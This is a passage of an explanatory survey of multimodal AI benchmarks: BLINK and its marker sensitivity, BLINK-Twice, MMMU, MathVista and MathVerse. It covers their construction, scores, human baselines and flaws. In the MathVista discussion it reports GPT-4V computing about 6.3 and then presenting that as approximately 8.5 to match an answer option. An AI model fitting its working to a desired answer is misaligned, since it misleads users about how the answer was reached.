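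Studies of what happens inside open models give better evidence for the subtitle. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), Fu, Bonnen and colleagues compared whole models with a direct readout of their image encoders on tasks such as depth and correspondence. The encoders' features supported much better answers than the models gave, which were often near chance. The paper reports that the visual information stayed accessible throughout the model and that tuning the prompt helped only a little. Training the language model helped most, which suggests that it had been failing to use the information it received. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found a similar gap in two small models. A simple classifier using their encoders' features solved two elementary geometry tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the difficulty lay in turning those features into the right words.

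Shahgir and colleagues tested the role of words directly, using SPair-71k, the source of BLINK's semantic correspondence items. They separated reference points that have a common name, such as a bicycle pedal, from those that don't, such as the junction between handlebars and stem. With four options and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B matched 65.3% of the named points and 47.9% of the unnamed ones. Comparing the model's internal features for the marked regions matched 68.6% of the named points and 61.6% of the unnamed ones. The model therefore used nearly all of the available information for named points, but much less of it for unnamed ones.

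They also tested the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B on matching random squiggles, and it scored 29.0%. After they taught it to call each squiggle by an ordinary word such as "cup" or "anchor", it scored 86.0%. Training on the matching task itself worked better, with scores of 98.7% on new squiggles and 99.4% on small mazes, a kind of shape it had not trained on.

"See but not perceive" is a fair summary of these open models if seeing means that the encoder registers the detail and perceiving means that the model uses it in its answer. The training results suggest that the models learned to rely on names, which further training can change. Researchers could not run the same internal checks on GPT-4V because its weights are not public, so the other explanations could still account for its low scores.

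### How the drawn marks change the ranking

The marks affect the results. At launch, Fu and colleagues tried circles of three sizes and two colours with GPT-4V, on 100 validation items from each of three tasks. Red worked better than grey on all three, and a radius of 10 pixels worked best on average, so they adopted it. The standard mark therefore suited GPT-4V, and other models might have done better with a different one.

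In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 16 marker styles that differed in colour, shape, size and label position. On BLINK's relative depth task, changing only the marker style moved some models' accuracy by up to about 15 points. On semantic correspondence, shifts of more than 10 points were common.

Changing the markers also changed the rankings. With the default red circle, the open model InternVL3-8B came joint fourth on relative depth with 76.5%. With a square, it fell to eighth with 63.5%. With larger label text, it came joint third with 77.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published percentages fit a set of 85 items, so each answer is worth about 1.2 points. Compared with its default result, the model got 11 more items wrong with the square and only one more right with the larger text. The fall is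 evidence of sensitivity to the mark, but the rise could easily be chance.

Feng and colleagues built VPBench, a much larger collection of depth and correspondence items, and compared marker styles on the same items to separate the two effects. For every model, at least one style changed accuracy by more than sampling noise could explain. On depth items, the shifts were typically smaller than on BLINK, and marker size and label position generally mattered more than colour or shape. Even so, changing the markers from red to blue moved Gemini 2.5 Flash past Llama 4 Scout into first place.

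Changing the image compression quality also reordered the models on BLINK's depth task, even though people can hardly see the difference between the settings. The same settings caused only one change of rank on MME, an older benchmark that mostly tests recognition and knowledge. Feng and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers release clean images with the coordinates of the markers, so that testers can average scores over several marker styles.

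*Perception Tokens Enhance Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2024) also changed the depth task. Its HardBLINK sets put three, four or five points on the same images, and the prompt no longer lists the answer choices. A guess is therefore less likely to be right, but the model still has to find and read the marks.

### BLINK-Twice and misleading first impressions

*BLINK-Twice* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests something different from BLINK, despite the similar name. It uses 345 photographs in which the first impression is wrong. In one, a golf ball close to the lens looks enormous, and a distant man seems to be holding it. In another, a dog blocks a man's face, so he appears to be wearing a dog mask. The seven categories are forced perspective, occlusion, chance alignment of foreground and background, look-alike colours and shapes, painted illusions, physical effects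 such as refraction, and frozen motion.

Most images come with two yes-or-no questions, one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes". Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o to edit some photographs so that the illusion became real. For example, hands that only seem to hold a hamburger in the original really hold one in the edited version, so the right answer changes. After manual checks, they kept 103 edited images. The full set has 896 questions.

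The strictest score gives credit only if a model correctly answers a group of four questions about an image and its edited version. Random guessing would succeed on 6.25% of groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 20 models, answered 66.7% of single questions correctly, both questions on 47.0% of images, and all four on 26.9% of groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 68.0% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 13.4% of those whose answer was "yes", a bias toward "no" that an average over single questions would partly hide.

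Ye and colleagues also scored the models' explanations, with one point for noticing the decisive visual clue and one for working out what was really there. GPT-4o came first with 0.60 out of 1, but it had also drafted the reference explanations and done the scoring, which may have favoured it.

Longer reasoning often helped. QVQ-72B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2-VL, answered 57.5% of single questions correctly, against 49.1% for Qwen2-VL-72B. It averaged more than 950 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while the reference explanations generally had fewer than 100. Showing the image a second time before the answer clearly improved some weaker models but did little for GPT-4o.

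That gain from a second look sets BLINK-Twice apart from BLINK, where people find most items easy at first sight. BLINK-Twice rewards checking a first impression against details. Its answers are also easy to put into words once someone has noticed the clue, so a good score would not show that a model can match two unnamed points or judge which of two surfaces is closer.

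## MMMU and university-level subject knowledge

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) was designed to require specialist knowledge, whereas most BLINK questions were designed to be answerable without it. MMMU's 11,550 questions come mainly from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. When Yue and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2023, they named ScienceQA as the closest earlier test, but most ScienceQA questions were at elementary or middle school level.

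### Subjects, images and splits

The items cover six disciplines, 30 subjects and 183 subfields.

| Discipline | Share of items | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and engineering | 26% | Agriculture, architecture and engineering, computer science, electronics, energy and power, materials, mechanical engineering |
| Science | 23% | Biology, chemistry, geography, mathematics, physics |
| Health and medicine | 17% | Basic medical science, clinical medicine, diagnostics and laboratory medicine, pharmacy, public health |
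| Business | 14% | Accounting, economics, finance, management, marketing |
| Art and design | 11% | Art, art theory, design, music |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | History, literature, psychology, sociology |

The makers chose subjects that regularly use images. They left out law and linguistics because they could not find enough suitable questions.

MMMU's images fall into 30 types. In the test set, diagrams are the most common, with 3,184 items, followed by tables (2,267), plots and charts (840), photographs (770) and chemical structures (573). The rarest type, advertisements, has only 10 items, too few to measure a model's accuracy reliably. About 7% of all items have more than one image, and in about 3% the answer options include images.

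The open questions, 6% of the items, need a short answer, such as a number. The other 94% are multiple choice.

MMMU's development set has five items per subject (150 in total), and its validation set has 30 per subject (900 in total). The remaining 10,500 items form the test set. Testers can put development items into the prompt as worked examples, although this didn't help the early models. Otter, for example, fell from 29.1% with no examples to 25.8% with three. The validation set is for choosing settings and quick evaluations. The project page, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*, announced a server for marking test answers in December 2023, and MMMU's makers have since published the correct answers.

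### How students collected the questions

More than 50 university students, including some of the paper's coauthors, collected questions for MMMU in the subjects they were studying. They took questions from textbooks and online material and wrote new ones where necessary. Each question had to be in English, include at least one image, be at college level and have one clear answer.

The students were told to avoid websites that prohibit copying. To reduce contamination, they were also told to avoid questions printed next to their answers and to prefer those with answers in a separate document or at the back of a textbook. This makes it less likely that a question and its answer appeared together in a model's training data, but the data would still contain both if it included the whole textbook.

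The students gathered about 13,000 questions. Yue and colleagues flagged possible duplicates by comparing wording and source URLs, reviewed them by hand, and then corrected typos and formatting errors. They rated every question as very easy, easy, medium or hard and removed the very easy ones, about 10% of the total. Of the remaining questions, 28% are easy, 45% medium and 27% hard. These ratings are the makers' judgements and are not based on test results.

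The MMMU paper describes no check for questions that a model can answer without the image. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), which presents a revised version of the benchmark, found that text-only models could answer some of the original questions.

### What two hard items demand

Yue and colleagues rate both of the following items as hard, but for different reasons.

The first question shows three images from a screening MRI of the breasts and asks what caused a finding in the left breast. The options are a susceptibility artefact (a distortion of the image, often caused by metal), a haematoma (a collection of blood), fat necrosis (dead fatty tissue) and a silicone granuloma (inflamed tissue around leaked silicone).

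- **Seen:** where the finding is in each image, its shape, and how bright it is compared with the tissue around it.
- **Known:** what each kind of image shows. Fat is usually bright on a T1-weighted image and fluid on a T2-weighted one. A subtraction image removes the scan taken before an injection of contrast agent from the one taken after it, which leaves the tissue that absorbed the agent. The test-taker also has to know how each of the four conditions usually looks.
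- **Inferred:** which condition fits all three images.

Memorising one typical picture of each condition may not be enough. Fat necrosis, for example, varies in appearance and can resemble cancer (*Variable appearances of fat necrosis on breast MRI*, 2008).

The second item is the transistor circuit from the first section. Solving it requires the values on the diagram, Ohm's law and two facts about transistors. The test-taker is told to neglect the voltage between the transistor's base and emitter, which puts the full 5 volts across the first resistor. Nearly all of the emitter current also flows through the collector, so the same current passes through the second resistor. The reasoning consists of working out which calculation to do first and how to combine the results.

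Someone could describe the circuit completely in two sentences, and a text-only model could then solve the problem. The scans are much harder to describe, and a person without medical training might not know which details to mention. MMMU therefore contains some items that require close inspection of the image and others in which the image mainly supplies a few numbers.

### Scores at launch

GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the MMMU test set, where random choice scores 23.9%, giving it a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.42. The best open models at launch were far behind, with BLIP-2 FLAN-T5-XXL at 34.0%, or 0.13 after correction, and LLaVA-1.5-13B at 33.6%.

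GPT-4 scored 33.8% from the text alone, and the best open models did no better with the images. These models also scored only slightly higher than the language models they were built on. BLIP-2 scored 2.8 points more than FLAN-T5-XXL, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 2.6 points more than Vicuna-13B.

GPT-4V's lead over text-only GPT-4 was much larger, at 21.9 points, but some of it may come from MMMU's rule of replacing unusable replies with random picks. If GPT-4 replied that it could not see the picture, it would have scored only at chance on that question, even if it could have worked out the answer from the text.

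Yue and colleagues also gave two text-only models some information from the images. Adding text extracted by optical character recognition raised FLAN-T5-XXL's score by 0.7 points and Vicuna-13B's by 0.9. Using captions from LLaVA-1.5 instead raised their scores by 0.7 and 1.7 points. The researchers concluded that MMMU requires models to interpret images and text jointly.

But weak captions could also explain these small gains, since LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on MMMU. In the caption experiment in the BLINK section, GPT-4 scored 47.2% on MMMU with captions written by GPT-4V. Yue and colleagues had found that it scored 34.9% on the validation set without captions. The prompts may have differed, but the 12-point gap suggests that good descriptions can replace the image for many items.

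The next table gives test-set accuracy in per cent by discipline.

| Discipline | Random choice | GPT-4, text only | BLIP-2 FLAN-T5-XXL | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social science | 22.8 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 76.3 |
| Art and design | 24.1 | 32.9 | 49.2 | 65.3 |
| Business | 24.9 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 64.3 |
| Health and medicine | 25.3 | 41.3 | 33.7 | 63.5 |
| Science | 21.6 | 30.6 | 27.3 | 48.4 |
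| Technology and engineering | 24.8 | 28.4 | 30.4 | 41.7 |

GPT-4V scored lowest in technology and engineering, which has the most items. An unweighted mean of the six disciplines would have given it an overall score of 59.9% instead of 55.7%.

Yue and colleagues attribute the higher scores in art and the humanities to more natural images and questions that need less reasoning. That explanation fits BLIP-2's scores, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4V did almost as well in business as in art. GPT-4V's ability to read tables is a likely reason. It correctly answered 61.8% of the questions with tables, while none of the five open models in the same comparison reached 30%.

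The humanities result also depends a lot on background knowledge. GPT-4 answered 82.1% of the 112 literature items correctly without the images, and GPT-4V scored 89.3% with them.

GPT-4V's lowest score in any subject was 27.0%, in electronics, where random choice scores 10.5%. Music was arguably a weaker subject, because GPT-4V scored 38.6% against 31.7% for random choice. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.18 for electronics and 0.10 for music.

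Scores fell as MMMU's difficulty ratings rose. GPT-4V, the best model at launch, scored 76.1% on easy items, 55.6% on medium ones and 31.2% on hard ones like the MRI scan and circuit questions. BLIP-2 scored 41.0%, 32.7% and 28.5%, so GPT-4V's lead shrank from 35 points on easy items to less than three on hard ones.

### The human baseline

For comparison, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 final-year college students, three for each subject. Each student answered the 30 validation items in their own subject. They could consult their textbooks but could not search the internet. The paper reports three scores:

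- worst: 76.2%
- medium: 82.6%
- best: 88.6%

GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the same 900 items.

The paper labels these scores "Expert", but the participants were undergraduates. A practising radiologist might do better on the MRI item than a final-year medical student. Nobody answered all 900 items, so each score must combine the results of 30 students, and the best score, 88.6%, presumably combines those of the top student in each subject. One student answering questions in all 30 subjects would probably score much lower.

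Luck may also account for most of the gap between the worst and best scores. Suppose all three students in a subject have the same ability and a true accuracy of 82.5%. On a test of only 30 items, each student's score would typically vary by about 7 points:

√(0.825 × 0.175 / 30) ≈ 0.069

With three such students, the highest score averages about 0.85 of that amount above the mean, and the lowest averages the same distance below it. That gives expected scores of about 88% and 77%, close to the reported 88.6% and 76.2%. The calculation treats all items as equally difficult, which somewhat overstates the effect of luck. Even so, the medium score is a better guide than the best score to how well a typical student does in their own subject.

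Developers often compare models' scores with the best human score. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, reports that the leading models have slightly surpassed it.

### What GPT-4V got wrong

Expert annotators reviewed 150 randomly chosen GPT-4V errors and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. Case studies in the appendix to the paper by Yue and colleagues illustrate these categories.

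In one example of a perceptual error, GPT-4V was given a diagram of the heart with the chambers labeled P, Q, R and S, and asked for the order in which blood passes through them. It named the chambers in the right order but matched them to the wrong letters.

In one of the knowledge errors, GPT-4V correctly read a table of pressures in a patient's heart but diagnosed a leaking mitral valve instead of a leaking aortic valve. A leaking aortic valve lets blood flow back into the left ventricle between beats, which raises the pressure there. The table gives that pressure as 45, above the normal range of 5 to 12, but GPT-4V did not interpret it correctly.

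One example of a reasoning error comes from a calculus question that asks for the dimensions of a cone-shaped cup that holds 36π cubic inches and uses the least material. GPT-4V set up the right equations but tested the answer options instead of solving them. It miscalculated two of the volumes, ended up with two candidates, and never chose between them. The question's text gives the shape and volume, so the picture of the cup isn't needed.

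Some errors have more than one cause. On one music question, GPT-4V misread both notes of an interval and showed gaps in its knowledge of music theory, so the annotators gave the error two labels. The sample also has only 150 errors, so the nine-point difference between perception and reasoning could be due to chance, and the percentages don't establish which weakness was most common.

The remaining errors include misunderstood text, refusals, failed answer extraction and mistakes in the benchmark itself. Misunderstood text is listed as 6% in the body of the paper but 4% in the chart in Yue and colleagues' CVPR 2024 version, which makes the total 100%.

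The annotators blamed 2% of the errors, or three cases, on faulty annotation. Examples in the appendix suggest that other answer keys may be wrong too. One item describes an outbreak of illness after a wedding and asks for the best measure of association between the illness and what the guests ate. GPT-4V chose the risk ratio, and the paper lists this as a correct answer, but the printed key is chi-square. Chi-square tests whether an association exists, not how strong it is, so GPT-4V's answer looks right and the key wrong. In a design item, the printed key and its explanation support different options. These cases are a reason not to expect even a perfect test-taker to score 100%, though they don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

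### Why MMMU depends on knowledge

MMMU requires specialist knowledge because its makers wanted to measure expert-level ability. They took this goal from a scale of artificial general intelligence (AGI) proposed by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, on which an "Expert AGI" performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. Yue and colleagues reasoned that college exams were a natural place to start, because they already test adults with training in a particular field. Questions that needed no specialist knowledge would not measure expertise, since someone can describe an MRI scan without being able to interpret it.

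Yue and colleagues also warn that MMMU is not a sufficient test for Expert AGI. An MMMU score can't be converted directly to the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and Expert AGI would have to do much more than pass college exams. The human baseline doesn't solve the conversion problem, since three students per subject are too few to locate a 90th percentile. They do argue that a strong score is necessary, which is plausible because a system that failed many undergraduate questions would hardly count as an expert across those fields.

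Because of this choice, a score doesn't show how much of a model's success comes from the image. One item shows a photograph of the brain stem and asks at which level certain nerve fibres enter it. GPT-4V correctly answered that they enter at the pontomedullary junction, but its explanation stated this as a fact of anatomy and did not refer to anything in the photograph. The answer earned full credit, while the correct physiology in the heart item earned none. A more knowledgeable language model can therefore raise an MMMU score by itself, much as a stronger language model raised the LLaVA models' scores on MMBench.

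The knowledge MMMU requires also makes it harder to judge a model's reasoning. *VisualPuzzles* (2025) compares MMMU with a new set of visual puzzles that need little specialist knowledge. Across a range of open models, the correlation between knowledge accuracy and reasoning accuracy was 0.8 on MMMU and 0.4 on the puzzles (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The weaker correlation on the puzzles suggests that reasoning results on MMMU depend more on what a model already knows. Correlation alone doesn't show that knowledge caused the better reasoning, though, because larger models tend to know more and reason better.

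## MathVista and mathematics in charts, figures and photographs

Lu and colleagues released MathVista in October 2023. It tests only mathematics, which is one of MMMU's 30 subjects. They defined mathematics broadly, so a test-taker may have to read a bar chart, add up prices in a table, find a length in a geometry diagram or work out the age gap between two people in a stained-glass window. Researchers still use the benchmark widely, and *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as one of the most authoritative in its field.

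### Twenty-eight old datasets and three new ones

Most of MathVista's 6,141 items come from 28 existing datasets. Nine of these already tested mathematics and supplied 2,666 items, including geometry problems, word problems and college science questions. The other 19 are general collections of questions about images, only some of which involve mathematics. To find the mathematical questions, Lu and colleagues selected those that had numeric answers or contained quantity words such as "fewest", "average" or "lower". Three annotators then voted on whether each of the 4,949 candidates needed mathematical reasoning. After the vote and a cap of 400 items per dataset, 2,739 remained.

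The annotators' instructions ruled out questions that only involve counting, reading or recognising numbers, but the dataset includes some anyway. One asks for the highest number shown on a clock. Another asks what the blue kite in the lower right corner of a photograph is shaped like, and the answer is an octopus. The kite question was probably considered for inclusion because it contains the word "lower".

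The researchers made three new datasets to fill gaps in the old ones:

- IQTest has 228 puzzles from online learning sites, such as number sequences and rotating shapes, and tests logical reasoning.
- FunctionQA has 400 questions about graphs of functions and tests algebra.
- PaperQA has 107 questions about tables, figures and charts in research papers released in August 2023. Models tested that autumn were unlikely to have trained on papers so recent.

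### Five task types and seven kinds of reasoning

The next table gives the number of items of each type in testmini, the 1,000-item subset used for nearly all published scores. The counts are inferred from the accuracies Lu and colleagues report for each type.

| Task type | Items in testmini | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure question answering | 269 (26.9%) | What is the difference between the largest and smallest bars in a chart? | 47.6 |
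| Geometry problem solving | 208 (20.8%) | How long is the arc WN of a circle if triangle IWN is equilateral and WN is 5? | 5π/3 |
| Math word problem | 186 (18.6%) | How many people in a competition did at least 60 push-ups? | 11 |
| Visual question answering | 179 (17.9%) | What is the age gap between the two people in a stained-glass window? | 4 years |
| Textbook question answering | 158 (15.8%) | What happens to organism C in a food chain if organism B increases? | It increases |

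The bar chart item takes two readings and a subtraction, 100 − 52.4. The geometry item takes more steps. The test-taker must see from the diagram that I is the centre of the circle, which makes the radius 5. The angles of an equilateral triangle are 60 degrees, so the arc is a sixth of the circumference, or 10π/6. This reasoning is about as close as MathVista comes to a proof. Every answer is an option, a number or a list, so a test-taker who guesses that I is the centre earns as much credit as one who can justify each step.

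The other three examples depend on different knowledge. The push-up results are in a stem-and-leaf plot, where a row with 6 on the left and 3677 on the right stands for 63, 66, 67 and 67. Bard misread the plot and reported that one competitor did 778 push-ups. The window question requires recognising Richard III and Anne Neville and recalling that they were born in 1452 and 1456. The food chain question involves no numbers.

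Lu and colleagues also label each item with one or more of seven kinds of reasoning. Items have 1.45 labels on average, so the shares of items with each label add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of reasoning | Share of items | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 34.1% | Basic operations and properties of numbers |
| Statistical | 30.5% | Interpreting data, averages, probability and trends |
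| Algebraic | 28.5% | Variables, equations, functions and their graphs |
| Geometric | 23.3% | Shapes, sizes, angles and areas |
| Numeric common sense | 14.0% | Everyday quantities such as times, ages and sizes |
| Scientific | 10.7% | Formulas, rates and proportions in scientific settings |
| Logical | 3.8% | Patterns, sequences and deduction |

An item's task type depends on its source dataset, so it doesn't always match the item's content. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, a question comparing a function's slope at two points is classed as textbook question answering, and one about the perimeter of a square as a math word problem. IQTest puzzles are classed as figure question answering, along with questions about bar charts.

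### Testmini, the test set and answer formats

The answers to the 1,000 testmini items are public, but Lu and colleagues withhold the answers to the 5,141 items in the test set. They put at least four items from each source into testmini and chose the rest in proportion to each source's size. Developers usually report testmini scores because they can calculate these themselves. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) uses testmini. The toolkit EvalScope also uses it by default, with its own prompt and method of checking answers.

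Lu and colleagues ran a few systems on both testmini and the test set and found only small differences. LLaVA scored 26.1% and 25.4%, respectively, and the best version of GPT-4 with captions scored 33.9% and 31.7%. The score for guessing frequent answers fell from 26.3% to 23.5%, probably because the researchers had picked the most frequent answers in testmini.

The multiple-choice items have 3.4 options on average and at most eight. Answers to the free-form items are whole numbers, decimals with one or two places, or lists. About 6.6% of all questions are in languages other than English, such as Chinese and Persian.

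The prompt states the required answer format, and a small slip in formatting the answer loses the whole mark. On the bar chart item, Bard calculated the right difference, 47.6, then wrongly rounded it to 47.7 and scored zero. Answer extraction seems to cause few errors. In a trial on 200 replies, GPT-4 extracted the answer correctly more than 99.5% of the time.

### Launch results

Bard scored highest among the models in the first preprint, at 34.8%. Lu and colleagues then tested GPT-4V by hand through its chat interface, and the final version of the paper reports a score of 49.9%. The table shows testmini accuracy in per cent.

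| Test-taker | All | Figures | Geometry | Word problems | Textbook | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17.9 | 18.2 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 19.6 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4, text only | 29.2 | 20.1 | 44.7 | 8.6 | 46.2 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4, captions and recognised text | 33.2 | 27.9 | 31.7 | 31.2 | 51.9 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA | 26.1 | 26.8 | 29.3 | 16.1 | 32.3 | 26.3 |
| Bard | 34.8 | 26.0 | 47.1 | 29.6 | 48.7 | 26.8 |
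| GPT-4V | 49.9 | 43.1 | 50.5 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 38.0 |
| People | 60.3 | 59.7 | 48.4 | 73.0 | 63.2 | 55.9 |

With two worked examples in its prompt and step-by-step reasoning, the text-only GPT-4 scored 29.2%, the best result without any information from the images. Lu and colleagues take such low scores as a sign that MathVista requires the images. The word problems support this, since GPT-4 scored 8.6% on them and GPT-4V 57.5%. The geometry scores don't, because GPT-4 came within six points of GPT-4V without the diagrams. Many geometry questions repeat in words what the diagram shows, a weakness that MathVerse was designed to expose.

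The researchers also gave GPT-4 captions written by Bard and text that a recognition program found in the image. With the same step-by-step prompting, its overall accuracy rose by four points. Accuracy on word problems, many of which use tables of prices or scores, rose by nearly 23 points, but accuracy on geometry fell by 13. Inaccurate captions may explain the fall. Bard described a shape that was 3/11 blue as a circle divided into four parts, one each in blue, green, yellow and red.

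When GPT-4 wrote short Python programs to calculate its answers from the captions and recognised text, it scored 33.9%, only nine items behind Bard. That was only seven items more than it scored by reasoning in words from the same captions, though Lu and colleagues credit the programs with more rigorous reasoning. Without information from the images, writing programs gave a lower score (26.0%) than reasoning in words.

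### Who the people were

The human score of 60.3% comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker needed at least a high school diploma and a long record of accepted work, and had to answer two elementary arithmetic problems correctly to qualify. Five workers answered each testmini question. In each session, a worker had 20 minutes to answer five test questions and the two qualifying problems.

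The result estimates how well ordinary adults do when working fairly quickly, not the highest score people could reach. About 31% of the items are at high school level and 11% at college level, and the workers' accuracy fell from 70.4% on elementary school items to 52.6% on college ones. GPT-4V beat the workers by about two points on both geometry and textbook questions, but that doesn't show it could match a mathematics teacher. GPT-4o was the first model to pass the human average, with 63.8% in May 2024, according to the MathVista repository.

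GPT-4V did badly on some items that people find easy. In slides for a talk, Lu and colleagues show a question about the highest amount a glass beaker measures. The answer is 400 ml, but GPT-4V, Bard and Gemini Pro all answered 600.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

In the check of 250 Bard responses described in the first section, about 15% had a right answer with a flawed explanation. If Bard answered about 35% of that sample correctly, as it did on testmini, more than 40% of its right answers had flawed explanations. A further 44.6% of responses had a wrong answer and a wrong explanation. Among the wrong explanations, 49.6% contained made-up facts, and 19.5% had sound reasoning but a wrong calculation. The judges were also Mechanical Turk workers, so they may have missed some errors in the harder mathematics.

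A model can get credit for a correct answer without seeing what the question asks about. One item asks whether an orange is larger than a car and shows a photograph with the orange close to the camera. Bard correctly answered "No", but explained that it couldn't see the orange and that oranges are generally smaller than cars.

Another item asks for the radius of a circle, which is 8.5. GPT-4V applied Pythagoras' theorem to the wrong triangle and got √161/2, or about 6.3. Its answer then gave this as approximately 8.5, one of the options. Lu and colleagues present this as an example of the model checking its own work, but it looks more like fitting the working to an available answer.

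A physics item has a similar problem. It asks for a man's speed when he leaves a water slide and when he lands, but the answer key has only the launch speed, 10.44 metres per second. GPT-4V calculated that correctly and earned full credit, although it wrongly added that the landing speed would be the same. The flight lasts 2.5 seconds, which puts the pool about 14 metres below the launch point, so he would land at about 19.5 metres per second.

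A model can also count correctly and still give the wrong answer. Bard was asked whether there were fewer cars in one place than matte objects in another. It correctly counted no cars and two objects, but answered "No" and scored zero.

### One total over mixed sources

A MathVista total can rise because a model reads charts better, calculates better or knows more geometry. In an invented test with ten items of each kind, two models have the same total but opposite strengths:

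| Model | Charts | Arithmetic | Geometry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 of 30 (60%) |

A company that wants to extract figures from business reports should choose A, and a geometry tutor should choose B. The total also depends on the mix of items. With ten more chart items and the same accuracy on each kind of item, A would score 67.5% and B 52.5%. MathVista's mix depends partly on which datasets were publicly available and on the cap of 400 items from each.

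Models with nearly equal overall scores can differ widely by question type. On the leaderboard in the MathVista repository, OmniLMM-12B has 34.9% and Bard 34.8%, a difference of one item. OmniLMM-12B answered 121 of the 269 figure questions correctly, and Bard answered 70. In geometry, Bard answered 98 of 208 correctly, and OmniLMM-12B answered 37, which is below the level of random choice.

A large gain can also come mostly from one task type. InternVL-Chat-V1.2 scored 47.7%, and its successor, V1.2-Plus, scored 59.9%. Of the 122 additional right answers, 91 were on word problems, where accuracy rose from 30.6% to 79.6%. The number of correct geometry answers didn't change. The cause of the jump can't be determined from the scores alone, but one possibility is that V1.2-Plus was trained on the datasets that supplied the items.

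Zhang and colleagues object that 19 of the 28 older datasets use photographs, plots and charts for peripheral tasks that don't directly test professional mathematical skills. These 19 datasets supply about 45% of MathVista's items. The objection is fair if someone treats the total score as a measure of mathematical ability, but Lu and colleagues also set out to cover everyday uses of numbers.

Scores for separate task types are more informative, though some of the finer categories are very small. Testmini has only 37 logical reasoning items, of which GPT-4V solved eight and LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter-V2 each solved nine. Lu and colleagues suggest that such results may reflect specific strengths of open models, but a one-item lead is weak evidence for that.

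There is some evidence in favour of a single total. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathVista MINI* analyses about 253,000 responses from 263 test-takers to the testmini items, using a Rasch model. This statistical model gives each test-taker one ability, θ, and each item one difficulty, z, and calculates the probability of a right answer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

The analysts fitted the model to 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest. Given one right and one wrong response chosen at random, the model assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct about 85% of the time. A single ability score can therefore predict many individual answers when test-takers vary widely in ability and items vary widely in difficulty.

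It is much less useful for comparing models with similar totals. In a Rasch model, two test-takers who answer every item and get the same total have the same estimated ability, and so the same predicted chance of getting each item right. The Rasch model would predict nearly equal geometry scores for OmniLMM-12B and Bard, but their scores differed by 61 items out of 208.

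## MathVerse and whether the diagram is read

MathVista's geometry questions often repeat in words what the diagram shows. Zhang and colleagues found the same in MMMU and in GeoQA, an older geometry dataset. One GeoQA problem states that AB is parallel to CD, line EF crosses them at E and F, EG bisects angle BEF, and angle 1 is 50 degrees. A student could redraw most of the figure from that text.

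Zhang and colleagues took 40 problems each from GeoQA, MathVista and MMMU and tested models first without the text that repeats what the diagram shows, then with the full text but no diagram. Most models were much less accurate without the repeated text, and some did worse than they did without the diagram. MathVerse, released in March 2024, builds this kind of comparison into every problem.

### Three kinds of text and six versions

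MathVerse has 2,612 problems at high school level: 1,746 in plane geometry, 332 in solid geometry and 534 on functions. About half come from GeoQA and two other geometry datasets, and the rest from public question websites. Twelve students with a strong science background sorted the wording of each question into three kinds:

- **Descriptive information** is what anyone can see at once in the diagram, such as two lines being diameters of a circle.
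- **An implicit property** takes a closer look, such as two lines being parallel or a function being periodic.
- **An essential condition** is a measurement or formula that the solution requires and the diagram doesn't supply, such as the size of an angle.

The students then removed these pieces from the text or moved them into the image, producing six versions of each problem and 15,672 items in all.

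One of the problems has all three kinds of information. AB and CD are two diameters of circle O (descriptive information), chord DE is parallel to AB (implicit property), and arc DE measures 50 degrees (essential condition). The task is to find angle BOC. Because arc DE measures 50 degrees, so does angle DOE. Triangle DOE has two equal sides, so its other angles are 65 degrees each. DE is parallel to AB, so angle BOD is also 65 degrees. COD is a straight line, so angle BOC is 180 − 65 = 115 degrees.

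| Version | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Text Dominant | Diameters, parallel chord, 50-degree arc, question | Diagram |
| Text Lite | Parallel chord, 50-degree arc, question | Diagram |
| Text Only | Same as Text Dominant | No image |
| Vision Intensive | 50-degree arc, question | Diagram |
| Vision Dominant | Parallel chord, question | Diagram with 50° marked on it |
| Vision Only | Only a general instruction to answer the question in the image | Diagram with 50° marked on it, plus the parallel chord and the question in print |

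The Text Only version of this problem has two possible answers. Angle BOC is 115 degrees if D is nearer to B, and 65 degrees if D is nearer to A. Only the diagram shows which is right, so even the most complete text doesn't always replace the diagram.

The three kinds of text are less distinct in practice than in the definitions. One problem asks for the surface area of a cylinder with a height of 10 cm and a radius of 6 cm. The Text Lite version leaves out the height, so the model already has to read it off the diagram. Some problems have no implicit property. In *Supplementary Material*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show a problem about the longest straw that fits into a drink can, and its Text Lite and Vision Intensive versions have the same wording.

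The annotators also added descriptions to questions that had few. For example, they added a sentence about a right triangle with a 70-degree angle to "Find x to the nearest hundredth". They therefore created some of the repetition in Text Dominant, and its extent doesn't show how common repetition is in other tests.

### What each comparison isolates

The difference between two versions is more informative than either score alone, because the underlying problem stays the same.

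| Comparison | What changes | What a fall suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Text Dominant to Text Only | The diagram disappears | The model was using the diagram |
| Text Dominant to Text Lite | The description disappears | Trouble getting the basic layout from the diagram |
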